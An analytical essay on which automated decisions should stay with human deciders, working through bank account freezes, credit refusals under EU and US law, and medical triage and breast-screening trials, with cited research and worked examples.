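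Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people already make these decisions when they write the system's rules. They reply that rules cannot settle cases that nobody foresaw. The second is that another AI system could check the original one. They reply that this lengthens the chain of checks without ending it in a person. The third is that a good system may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to challenge. They accept this, but say it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them. They also expect the difficulty to grow as systems perform better, because the person in charge will find it harder to justify disagreeing with them.

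The first reply covers only some of the Core. A speeding fine from a roadside camera is coercive, but the rule behind it can be complete, with a speed limit, a measurement and a fixed penalty. Having an officer issue every fine would achieve little if a named official answers for the cameras. It also doesn't follow that the person who answers for a decision has to make it. In the older system of government that Engin and colleagues describe, a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under their authority, though civil servants must have made nearly all of them. Engin and colleagues could respond that those civil servants were also people and could lose their jobs.

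The argument from democratic legitimacy is about states. On this view, a technology platform is ultimately accountable to its shareholders rather than to citizens, and no voluntary commitment can change that, so a bank gains no democratic legitimacy by employing someone to approve account freezes. A more modest version of the test does apply to companies, because company law already requires directors whom a court can penalise, and the bank can name a manager who answers for its freezes. That manager needs the power to change the system. Otherwise, the bank has only decided in advance who will take the blame.

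The freeze looks coercive because it keeps the electrician from her own money. If the Core were applied strictly to a bank, a person would have to order the freeze, and the £8,600 might be gone by then.

### Reasons and a chance to reply

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a system that Nevada planned for unemployment benefit appeals. The system would read the transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, and a human referee would review each recommendation and sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

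Under this test, a decision needs a human decider if the person affected is owed reasons and a chance to dispute them. It is unclear whether Nevada's plan would pass. A person signs reasons that software wrote, and five minutes is little time to read a transcript. Agreeing with the software is also easier, because a referee who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

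Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on existing procedural protections in American law. Caputo explains why reasons are useful even to a reviewer who lacks expertise. A court may be unable to judge whether an agency reached the right technical answer, but it can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Language models make that last check harder because they can write a fluent justification for almost any result, so a well-written justification no longer shows that anybody weighed the case.

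Huq is less troubled by machine decisions that come without reasons. He argues that the people who build a system supply reasons when they choose its goals and data, and that the state often acts without explaining itself, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. This is a good answer to the complaint that machine decisions are arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone whose file contains a mistake.

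Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq considers a cheaper safeguard that would let only people who narrowly fail the system's threshold appeal to a person. He is sceptical even of that, because reviewers may introduce new errors and some undeserving people will win their appeals. The safeguard could also exclude the people with the best grounds for appeal, since someone whom the system has confused with a criminal may score far beyond the threshold.

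The argument for hearing people out applies to companies as much as to governments, since the customer often has information the system lacks. The electrician has an invoice and can explain who the supplier is. But if the bank asks her before freezing the account, it risks warning the criminal who may control it. The bank also can't fully explain its reasons, because the details would show fraudsters what to avoid. The bank can give her a prompt hearing, but only after the freeze and with a partial explanation.

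### Attention to the individual case

Some writers think people deserve decisions based on their own circumstances rather than those of similar customers. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can provide it. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that people who argue for replacing flawed human deciders overlook the special moral and emotional considerations involved in decisions about people.

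Huq replies that a machine can take in individual evidence, and that people generalise all the time. But he thinks the difference between individual and statistical evidence matters in one situation, when someone is held responsible for a past act. He uses an example from the philosophy of evidence, in which a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both have good grounds, but only the friend's evidence depends on what the screen was showing. Huq thinks the owner's kind of evidence is good enough for a prediction. It is less suitable for assigning responsibility, because a penalty based on statistics falls on people whatever they did and so gives them no reason to behave.

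This distinction gives the bank grounds for treating an account freeze differently from a closure. If the bank freezes the electrician's account because nine in ten such payments turn out to be fraudulent, it is taking a precaution based on a prediction. Closing the account and recording her as a fraudster is an accusation, so it should depend on evidence about what she did. Huq doubts, however, that the distinction creates a right to a human decision, since software could look for that evidence too.

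Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give another reason to reserve decisions for people. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be open to judgement. A juror can think "there but for the grace of God" because the juror could one day be the defendant, which a machine could never be. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say this would hold even if machines produced better results in every practical respect. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle.

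Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that exchanging roles serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. Huq answers that mercy is a favour, so nobody can have a right to it. The argument about roles is even weaker in a company. A fraud analyst might well have their own account frozen one day, but bank customers are not governing themselves as citizens on a jury are.

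Individual attention can also produce unequal treatment. Huq reports that differences between judges grew sharply after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, and nearly doubled in some districts. The same could happen at a bank that let each analyst decide how much suspicion justified holding a customer's money. One analyst might release the electrician's money after a phone call while another kept an identical customer waiting until Monday.

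### Acceptance by the people affected

A board could also ask people how they want tasks divided between people and AI. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed American online workers about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story. Each respondent rated a single task and then chose one of four arrangements: a person alone, a person with help from AI, AI with help from a person, or AI alone. The most common choice was a person with help from AI. No task had an average answer in favour of full automation.

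These results are a weak basis for a list of reserved decisions. Each task got only about ten answers, split between two versions of the survey, and people disagreed widely. Their agreement was 0.06 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would give to someone else, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.59. The harm that failure would cause had no statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People were apparently reporting what they thought machines could do in 2019, and machines can do far more now.

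The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may give way to demands for AI ones. Huq expects that much of what people find dehumanising today will seem mundane to their children.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail about what people fear losing, based on five workshops with 60 participants in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. The scenarios included credit scoring and the screening of job applicants. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but rigid and largely incapable of moral judgement. They valued "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. The electrician would want the same thing, perhaps someone who could release £200 for the weekend while the bank investigates. A board could write such exceptions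 into its rules, however opinion about AI changes. It might even let software release the money, and negotiability would then no longer be a reason to reserve the decision for people.

Popular choices can be bad ones. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, was using a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. Residents objected, and according to Huq the city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer defective pipes.

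Acceptance matters to a company because unhappy customers can leave, unlike people who depend on a benefits office. But the bank would have to decide whom to ask. Customers who have lost money to fraud may want faster freezes, while those who have spent a weekend without a working card may want a person to check first.

### One error repeated everywhere

A faulty system makes the same mistake for every customer who fits the pattern, while a careless clerk's mistakes are scattered. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, sent people automated notices of debts to the state. As Engin and colleagues recount, the government gradually removed human review of the notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

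Some harmful patterns are invisible in any single case. Suppose the bank's system treats large, irregular payments as suspicious. Electricians, musicians and builders are paid that way, so the system freezes their accounts more often than those of people on salaries. Each freeze might last a day and look reasonable in the case file, but the bank has in effect made self-employment a ground for suspicion. If several banks rent the same system, switching between them won't help.

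Engin and colleagues therefore add a second level to the Non-Delegable Core, for harms that build up across many decisions. At this level they want continuous monitoring by an institution that can see the whole pattern and has the power to correct it. They don't ask for a person in each case, because someone who sees one file at a time would also miss the pattern. This part of their argument suits companies well, since private platforms do most of the moderating and ranking of online content, two of their main examples.

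The test doesn't cover decisions that a company makes only once, such as a merger. It also doesn't distinguish AI from any other uniform procedure, such as the insurer's bad instruction about stained floorboards. For the bank, the test supports reserving the power to change or withdraw the freezing rule, and it requires regular figures on which customers the system freezes.

### Splitting the freeze

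The tests conflict partly because "freezing the account" is several decisions, and they don't all have to happen at the same speed. The bank could divide them like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The rule: which payments are suspicious, and how many mistaken freezes to accept | Directors, on advice from the fraud team | Every quarter, using figures on who was affected |
| The case: stopping a payment | The system | Within seconds |
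| The case: keeping the account frozen | A fraud analyst who has tried to reach the customer | Within two hours |
| The case: closing the account or recording the customer as a fraudster | A manager with evidence about that customer | Before it takes effect |
| The appeal | Someone senior who had no part in the case | Within one working day |

The system still acts in time to stop a theft, but it can impose only a short hold by itself. The electrician's case gets looked at even if she doesn't complain, and the analyst can hear about the invoice by phone. Directors can be most useful in deciding how many innocent customers the bank is willing to inconvenience, and that decision is theirs.

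With the cautious setting, the analysts would review 1,000 freezes a month. At fifteen minutes each, that is 250 hours, or about two full-time staff, plus cover for nights and weekends. With the aggressive setting, the bank would need about six full-time staff. The directors should see these figures when they choose the threshold, because a rule that produces more freezes than the analysts can examine would make the second stage a formality.

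The bank must also decide what happens if nobody reviews a case in time. If the hold continues, the system has in effect decided on the longer hold without a person. If it lapses, a criminal may get the money when reviewers are busy. As a compromise, the bank could narrow the hold after two hours, still blocking the suspicious payment but letting the customer use the card and pay wages to people already on the payroll. The automatic hold could be that narrow from the start, although this would leave a criminal with some access.

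Engin and colleagues would probably not be satisfied if the freeze fell within their Core, because a person gets involved only after the system has acted. Huq argues that a right to a human decision can only sensibly mean human judgement after a machine has classified somebody, since people already shape every system before then. They disagree about whether a two-hour hold is itself a decision or only a pause before one. It is only a pause for most customers, but it has already done some of the harm to the electrician stranded at a petrol station at midnight.

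## Refusing credit

Most loan applicants can wait a day for a decision. Speed is therefore a weak reason to let software refuse credit, although it favoured automatically freezing the electrician's account when the bank suspected a theft. The dispute is mainly about whether loan officers decide better than software, and what a lender owes the people it turns away.

### From application to refusal

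Suppose a care worker who moved from Portugal to Germany fourteen months ago applies online for a €6,000 loan to replace her car. She enters her income, rent and debts, and the lender buys a report on her from a credit reference agency, which collects records of people's borrowing. A statistical model compares her with similar earlier borrowers and produces a *credit score*, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. She has a "thin file", meaning a very short borrowing record, and the model estimates a 12% chance that she will default.

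The lender then applies a cut-off. Suppose it earns €600 when a borrower repays and loses €5,400 when one defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the loan makes money on average only when 600 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 5,400 × *p*, so *p* must be below 10%. At 12%, the lender would expect to lose €120, so the software refuses the loan.

Of every hundred applicants with her score, though, 88 would have repaid. The score doesn't show which 88, so the refusal is not a miscalculation. A loan officer can improve on that decision only by finding information the model didn't have, such as her permanent employment contract or ten years of repaid loans in Portugal.

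| Stage | What a person can do | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct an error or ask for a missing document | One applicant's file, if something prompts them to open it |
| Score and cut-off (the rule) | Choose the model and set the cut-off | Default and refusal rates for thousands of applicants |
| Refusal (the case) | Stop the refusal or offer other terms | The file and the score, but perhaps not what produced the score |
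| Notice | Check that the reasons are the real ones | The draft letter and the main factors in the score |
| Appeal | Decide again | The file, plus whatever the applicant adds |

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes a version of this process used by American car lenders. Software approves the clean applications, rejects the riskiest and refers others, including any with inconsistent data, to a credit analyst. The analyst can phone the car dealer to sort out a discrepancy, or notice that an old bankruptcy still lowers the score of someone whose finances have recovered. The analyst can also suggest a guarantor, a bigger deposit or a cheaper car. But the analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation, and never sees the applications that the software rejects.

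Lenders in the same market differ widely in how much they leave to software. Ford Credit relies almost entirely on software, Nissan's finance company has people decide more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank has people decide all of its loans. Khoei also describes a scorecard for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a US government agency, with only two results, "accept" and "refer". Software can accept an application, but a human underwriter has to review any application it refers, which is very close to a rule reserving refusals for people.

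### When a score counts as a decision

A lender might argue that its loan officer made the decision and the software only supplied a number. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar argument from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her its data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

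SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, so the main question under Article 22 of the GDPR was whether a score counts as a decision about the applicant. The Court thought "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. It also relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

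The judges were also concerned that applicants would have no way to get an explanation of the score from anyone. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The judgment means that this kind of scoring is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 covers it, and that a board takes a risk if it relies on a loan officer who nearly always follows the score. Directors can ask for the *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that the human reviewer changes. The Court set no minimum, and a low rate might only mean that the score is good. But if officers have changed three results in 10,000, the lender will struggle to show that it doesn't draw strongly on the score.

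SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender. The position is simpler when a lender does its own scoring and its software sends the refusal, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers.

### Explanations and human review in Europe

The Court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

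The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* says that the credit scoring agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not hand over the algorithm. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it may have to show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

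A formula with forty weights would not help the care worker, but if the lender wrote to her that it had counted only fourteen months of German records and ignored her loans in Portugal, she could send the Portuguese records.

Consumers now have a more specific right under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask for human intervention. This consists of:

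- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing;
- a chance to give their own view;
- a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

When the lender refuses a loan, it must promptly tell the applicant that the assessment was automated, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Where relevant, it must also refer them to debt advice.

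The directive's right is wider than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, even if a loan officer made the final decision. But applicants must request the review, which takes place only after the automated processing, and according to the preamble it need not lead to a loan. The directive therefore guarantees an appeal, while Article 22 still governs whether the original refusal can be automated.

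Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law and had to apply it from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them, including Germany, France and Ireland, for failing to report full transposition, the Cyprus News Agency reported. Spain also missed the November 2026 date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so a lender operating across Europe has to check each country's law. Offering the review everywhere now would probably be simpler.

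### Reasons without a human decider in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, and neither law requires a person to make the decision or hear an appeal. In Ohio, the care worker might learn that her credit history was too short, and her practical remedy would be to try another lender.

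The 2026 changes to Regulation B left in place the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) in April, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Most importantly, the CFPB now takes the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover *disparate impact*, which the consumer advocates at NCLC define as liability for practices that look neutral but adversely affect people in a protected class. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts credit programmes that commercial lenders run for disadvantaged groups.

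The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading.

The change means a board needs to monitor refusal rates across ethnic groups. The care worker can learn from a refusal letter that her file is thin, but not that the lender refuses one ethnic group twice as often as another with the same record of repayment. A loan officer reading one file at a time won't see that either. With less pressure from the regulator, an American lender may stop producing these figures unless its directors ask for them.

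### Whether loan officers decide better

The main reason to involve a person is the risk of exclusion. In the preamble to their directive, the European Parliament and Council call the stakes high because credit scores affect access to housing, electricity and telephone services as well as loans. Exclusion can also be self-perpetuating. Someone with little credit history can't get the loan that would add to it, and the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A loan officer can break this cycle by approving a few such people on other evidence, although a lender could also use software to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off.

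Loan officers, however, are slower and less consistent than automated systems, and they are open to commercial pressure. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) provides unusually strong evidence because it uses a randomised experiment. A large American car lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the system or to its human underwriters. The experiment covered about 2 million applications, of which 140,000 became loans.

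| | Machine compared with human underwriters |
|---|---|
| Profit on each loan | 2.7 percentage points higher, or 10.2% |
| Default rate | 1.6 percentage points lower, or 6.8% |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

The machine and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The machine did better by a wider margin on complex loans, which weakens the usual argument that people are most useful in difficult cases. Some of the humans' poor results seem to come from their incentives. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers whose loan was more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters could win more business by keeping risky customers' loans just below that limit. Among loans just below it, Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's default rate was 8 percentage points lower after three years.

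These results show that the machine was better for the lender. Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more interest. More importantly for a rule about refusals, the experiment could measure defaults only on loans the company made. The other 1.86 million applications were refused or went to a competitor, and nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. An underwriting method could have a very low default rate and still turn away thousands of reliable people.

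Machines may also lose their advantage when conditions change. Khoei studied nearly 180,000 loans from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, comparing borrowers just above and below credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumped. At Nissan, for example, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. These borrowers are much alike, so Khoei could attribute a difference in their default rates to whether a machine or a person made the decision. Default rates did not differ significantly before the COVID-19 pandemic, but afterwards they rose on automated loans relative to loans that people had approved.

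Human underwriters had responded to the pandemic by making smaller, shorter loans. Khoei also thinks they discounted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. The lenders moved only a little work from software to people, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A board that wants to rely on human judgement in a shock therefore has to employ the underwriters beforehand.

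Letting a person adjust the score may work better than leaving the decision entirely to either the person or the model. In Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), *Machine plus man*, a randomly chosen half of a group of lenders got a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit score. When they departed from the model's recommended credit limit, late payments fell by more and sales orders grew, according to Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*. But these lenders were firms giving credit to business customers they may have known for years, whereas an online lender knows far less about the care worker.

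*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender that replaced its loan officers' decisions with an AI's in 2021, then brought the officers back in 2023 to decide on the AI's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when they used "soft" information, which doesn't fit in a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The lender's instructions may matter too. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

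The research these papers cite on discrimination mostly favours automation. Jansen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bartlett and co-authors as evidence that algorithmic lenders discriminate less than traditional ones, and Khoei cites a 2024 study by Howell and co-authors to similar effect. A lender that returns refusal decisions to human staff could therefore bring back prejudice that automation had reduced. But a model that treats identical files identically can still discriminate by relying on a factor, such as length of residence, that disadvantages immigrants.

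The car-loan studies used scoring systems, and the one in the experiment dates from 2013. A language model can now read the care worker's Portuguese bank statements and prompt her for a missing payslip. The need to gather awkward information is therefore a weaker reason to employ a loan officer, though someone still has to decide whether the lender should trust what she sends.

### Three ways to reserve refusals

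A lender could have a person decide every refusal, only some of them, or only appeals.

Having a person decide every refusal makes most sense for mortgages, where the loans are large and applicants don't expect an answer in seconds. On a €300 purchase in instalments, a review could cost more than the lender would earn. Reviewers also have nothing to add to many refusals, such as when an applicant has no income and three unpaid loans. Someone who sees a hundred of these in a row will get used to agreeing, and may then agree with the refusal of the care worker too. If reviewers routinely agree out of habit, the lender's decisions may still legally count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling, even though it pays for reviewers.

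Reviewing only borderline cases saves that effort, but the lender has to define "borderline" well. Doubt about the data is a better trigger for review than a score near the cut-off. That doubt could come from a thin file, records that contradict each other, or a change in income since the last report. Reviewing scores near the cut-off would catch the care worker at 12% but, like the appeals for near misses that Huq discusses, it would miss her if the agency had mixed up her file with a stranger's. It might not have helped the Austrian phone customer either, if her score really was good.

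Vulnerable customers are harder to identify. The directive bars lenders from using health data to assess whether someone can repay, so a lender can't simply have its scoring system look for signs of illness. The lender can instead let any applicant ask to speak to a person before the decision, without giving a reason.

Appeals are the cheapest of the three, and the directive already requires a review on request. Applicants also send in new evidence that the software didn't have. But a recent immigrant may not know that they can appeal, or may borrow elsewhere at a worse rate instead, and in both cases the lender won't hear from them.

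For ordinary consumer loans, it is probably best to have a person review refusals where the data are doubtful and to offer everyone an appeal. The software could then make the other refusals alone, if an exception in Article 22 covers them. The results at the 125% line suggest that reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on how many loans they approve, and that reviewers should record what they learned that the model didn't have. The board could also decide in advance which kinds of economic shock would send more cases to people, and who would handle them.

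### Harmful approvals

Refusals get special treatment partly because they are easy to see. A refused applicant has a letter to dispute. Someone who gets a loan has no complaint at first and was free to turn it down. If the loan proves unaffordable, the harm appears months later as missed payments, and the borrower may not connect it with the lender's assessment.

But the directive treats unaffordable lending as a central problem. Lenders must assess applicants in the applicants' own interest, to prevent over-indebtedness, and may lend only if the assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A wrong approval can also be harder to correct than a wrong refusal. The lender can reverse a refusal the next day, but under Article 18 it can't use its own faulty assessment as grounds to cancel a loan or change it to the borrower's disadvantage, unless the borrower knowingly hid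 or falsified information.

A rule that reserves only refusals for people can make this worse. Reviewers who can overturn refusals but never see approvals can only increase lending. The lender's figures may not reveal the damage, because a borrower who falls behind on rent to keep up the loan payments counts as a success. The rule also doesn't cover the terms of a loan. If the care worker's lender approves her at 19% interest when the evidence from Portugal would have justified 9%, no reviewer sees her file, because she wasn't refused.

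Having a person approve every loan would lose most of the benefit of automation. Directors could instead set the affordability rule themselves, including how much income must remain after rent and existing debts. They could also have staff call a sample of recent borrowers each quarter and ask what those borrowers had stopped paying for.

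## Medical triage and refusal of treatment cover

An unaffordable loan takes months to harm the borrower, but in a hospital a wrong decision or a right one made too late can kill a patient within hours.

Suppose a 79-year-old woman falls at home and arrives by ambulance at a crowded emergency department. A nurse decides how soon a doctor should see her. The doctor finds a broken hip on the X-ray, and a surgeon repairs it. Ten days later, her insurer decides how much longer it will pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home. Different boards answer for these decisions, although discussions of AI in healthcare often group them together.

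| Decision | Board that answers for it | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to see first | The hospital's | An urgent patient gets worse in the waiting room |
| What is wrong, and how to treat it | The hospital's or clinic's for how staff use a tool, and the software maker's for whether it works | A doctor misses a disease or gives the wrong treatment |
| Whether to pay | The insurer's, even if another company reviews its claims | The patient pays or goes without |

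A policy that "a clinician decides" also means something different in the last row, because the insurer's doctor has probably never met the teacher and works for a company that saves money when it refuses to cover her treatment.

### Whom to see first

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. The nurse works through four questions:

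1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment immediately, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
4. If the answer is two or more, are the pulse, breathing or oxygen level in a danger zone? If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

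The teacher is alert, her pain is bearable and her pulse is normal. She needs an X-ray and blood tests, so she looks like level 3. But she takes a blood thinner and hit her head when she fell, so she could be bleeding into her brain. A nurse who knew both facts would choose level 2. Software that reads her medical records might find the blood thinner sooner than a hurried nurse would, but it can't account for the blow to her head unless someone records it.

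*Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) analysed 5.3 million visits in northern California. Of the patients who turned out to need a life-stabilising treatment, nurses had put only about 66% in the top two urgency levels. A hospital board considering AI triage should ask for the same figure for the software.

Studies of AI triage often report overall accuracy, which counts missing an emergency and rating a minor case too urgent as equal mistakes. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites a tool called KATE that reached 75.7% accuracy, against 59.8% for nurses. Suppose two systems each assess the same 1,000 patients. The first misses 5 urgent cases and rates 195 minor ones too urgent, so it is 80% accurate. The second misses 20 urgent cases and rates 80 minor ones too urgent,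 so it is 90% accurate but misses four times as many urgent cases.

Field evidence on AI triage is limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found only six studies from 2020 to 2025, with between 146 and 22,272 patients each. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with emergency doctors on 138 patients in Riyadh, excluding anyone who needed immediate resuscitation. If one in ten of those patients were urgent, the study would include only about 14 urgent cases, too few to determine whether the system is safe or dangerous.

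*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomised 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard ones. Compared with the Manchester Triage System, the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. These effects look too large for a change in how staff sort the queue, which mainly helps people who would have deteriorated while waiting. The margin of error for the death figure is also surprisingly narrow. If it comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, it implies roughly 500 deaths, or more than 4% of patients, when emergency departments normally lose well under 1%. A board should wait for another hospital to repeat the result.

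Until then, a hospital can run the software silently alongside its nurses and count how many patients it scored as minor later went to intensive care. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes an Illinois bill that would instead stop AI from making triage decisions that belong to nurses.

### When waiting for a person is dangerous

Rationing is harsher than triage, where patients are put in order but all are eventually seen. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, the one who doesn't get it may die. By most of the tests for reserving a decision, a person should make this choice. The harm is irreversible, and no calculation can settle whether the bed should go to the sicker patient or to the one more likely to survive. The family of the patient who is refused the bed will also want to know who decided, and why.

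The objection is that patients can die while waiting for a person to assess them. Suppose twelve patients arrive almost together and the only triage nurse needs five minutes for each. The teacher is last, so she waits 55 minutes to be assessed. Software could use the ambulance crew's notes to flag her within seconds. But if the hospital, to protect patients, required a nurse to approve every priority before it took effect, the teacher could still bleed for most of an hour.

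This is a good reason to let software raise an alarm, but not to let it turn someone away. The hospital could allow the system to call a nurse to any patient at once, while only a nurse could move a patient down the list. But a nurse who goes to the teacher leaves someone else waiting. Too many alarms would slow down care for everybody, so the hospital would have to limit them to the number its nurses can answer.

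In many countries, committees decide how much weight to give urgency, waiting time and expected benefit in allocating donor organs, and software then ranks the patients. A surgeon can decline an organ that doesn't suit a particular patient, but doesn't pick the recipient from the whole waiting list. This makes transplants a harder case for the view that a person must make every life-and-death choice, because people have set the rule and few patients would feel safer if each surgeon chose by instinct.

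Allocating the last intensive-care bed differs from allocating a donated kidney because a doctor on the spot may find a way to avoid the choice. A recovering patient might be well enough to move to a ward, or another hospital might have space. Ranking two patients for one bed would never identify either option. This is a better reason to keep a doctor involved than any general claim about human wisdom, but it applies only if a doctor is available. The hospital's rule should therefore name a deputy and state what happens if neither doctor answers within, say, ten minutes.

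### Removing one of two readers

In diagnosis, the best evidence that a hospital can safely remove some human work comes from breast screening. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a system in which software first scored each scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

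The first results, from 80,033 women, were mainly a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

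Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The latest results therefore concern *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 12% fewer with AI. The drop was not statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, which was the trial's purpose. The share of all cancers detected at screening was also 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

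The MASAI trial supports dropping the second reader for most scans, but not both readers, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. Screening is also unusually easy to check, because the same question comes up thousands of times and later diagnoses reveal the mistakes.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as an additional reader. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. The software could not dismiss a concern raised by a radiologist. A hospital short of radiologists will prefer the MASAI design, but one mainly worried about missed cancers may prefer to pay for the extra check.

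### Utah's prescribing pilot

A company can also plan to reduce human approval as evidence builds up. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. An AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but in a renewal someone has already chosen the drug.

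| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

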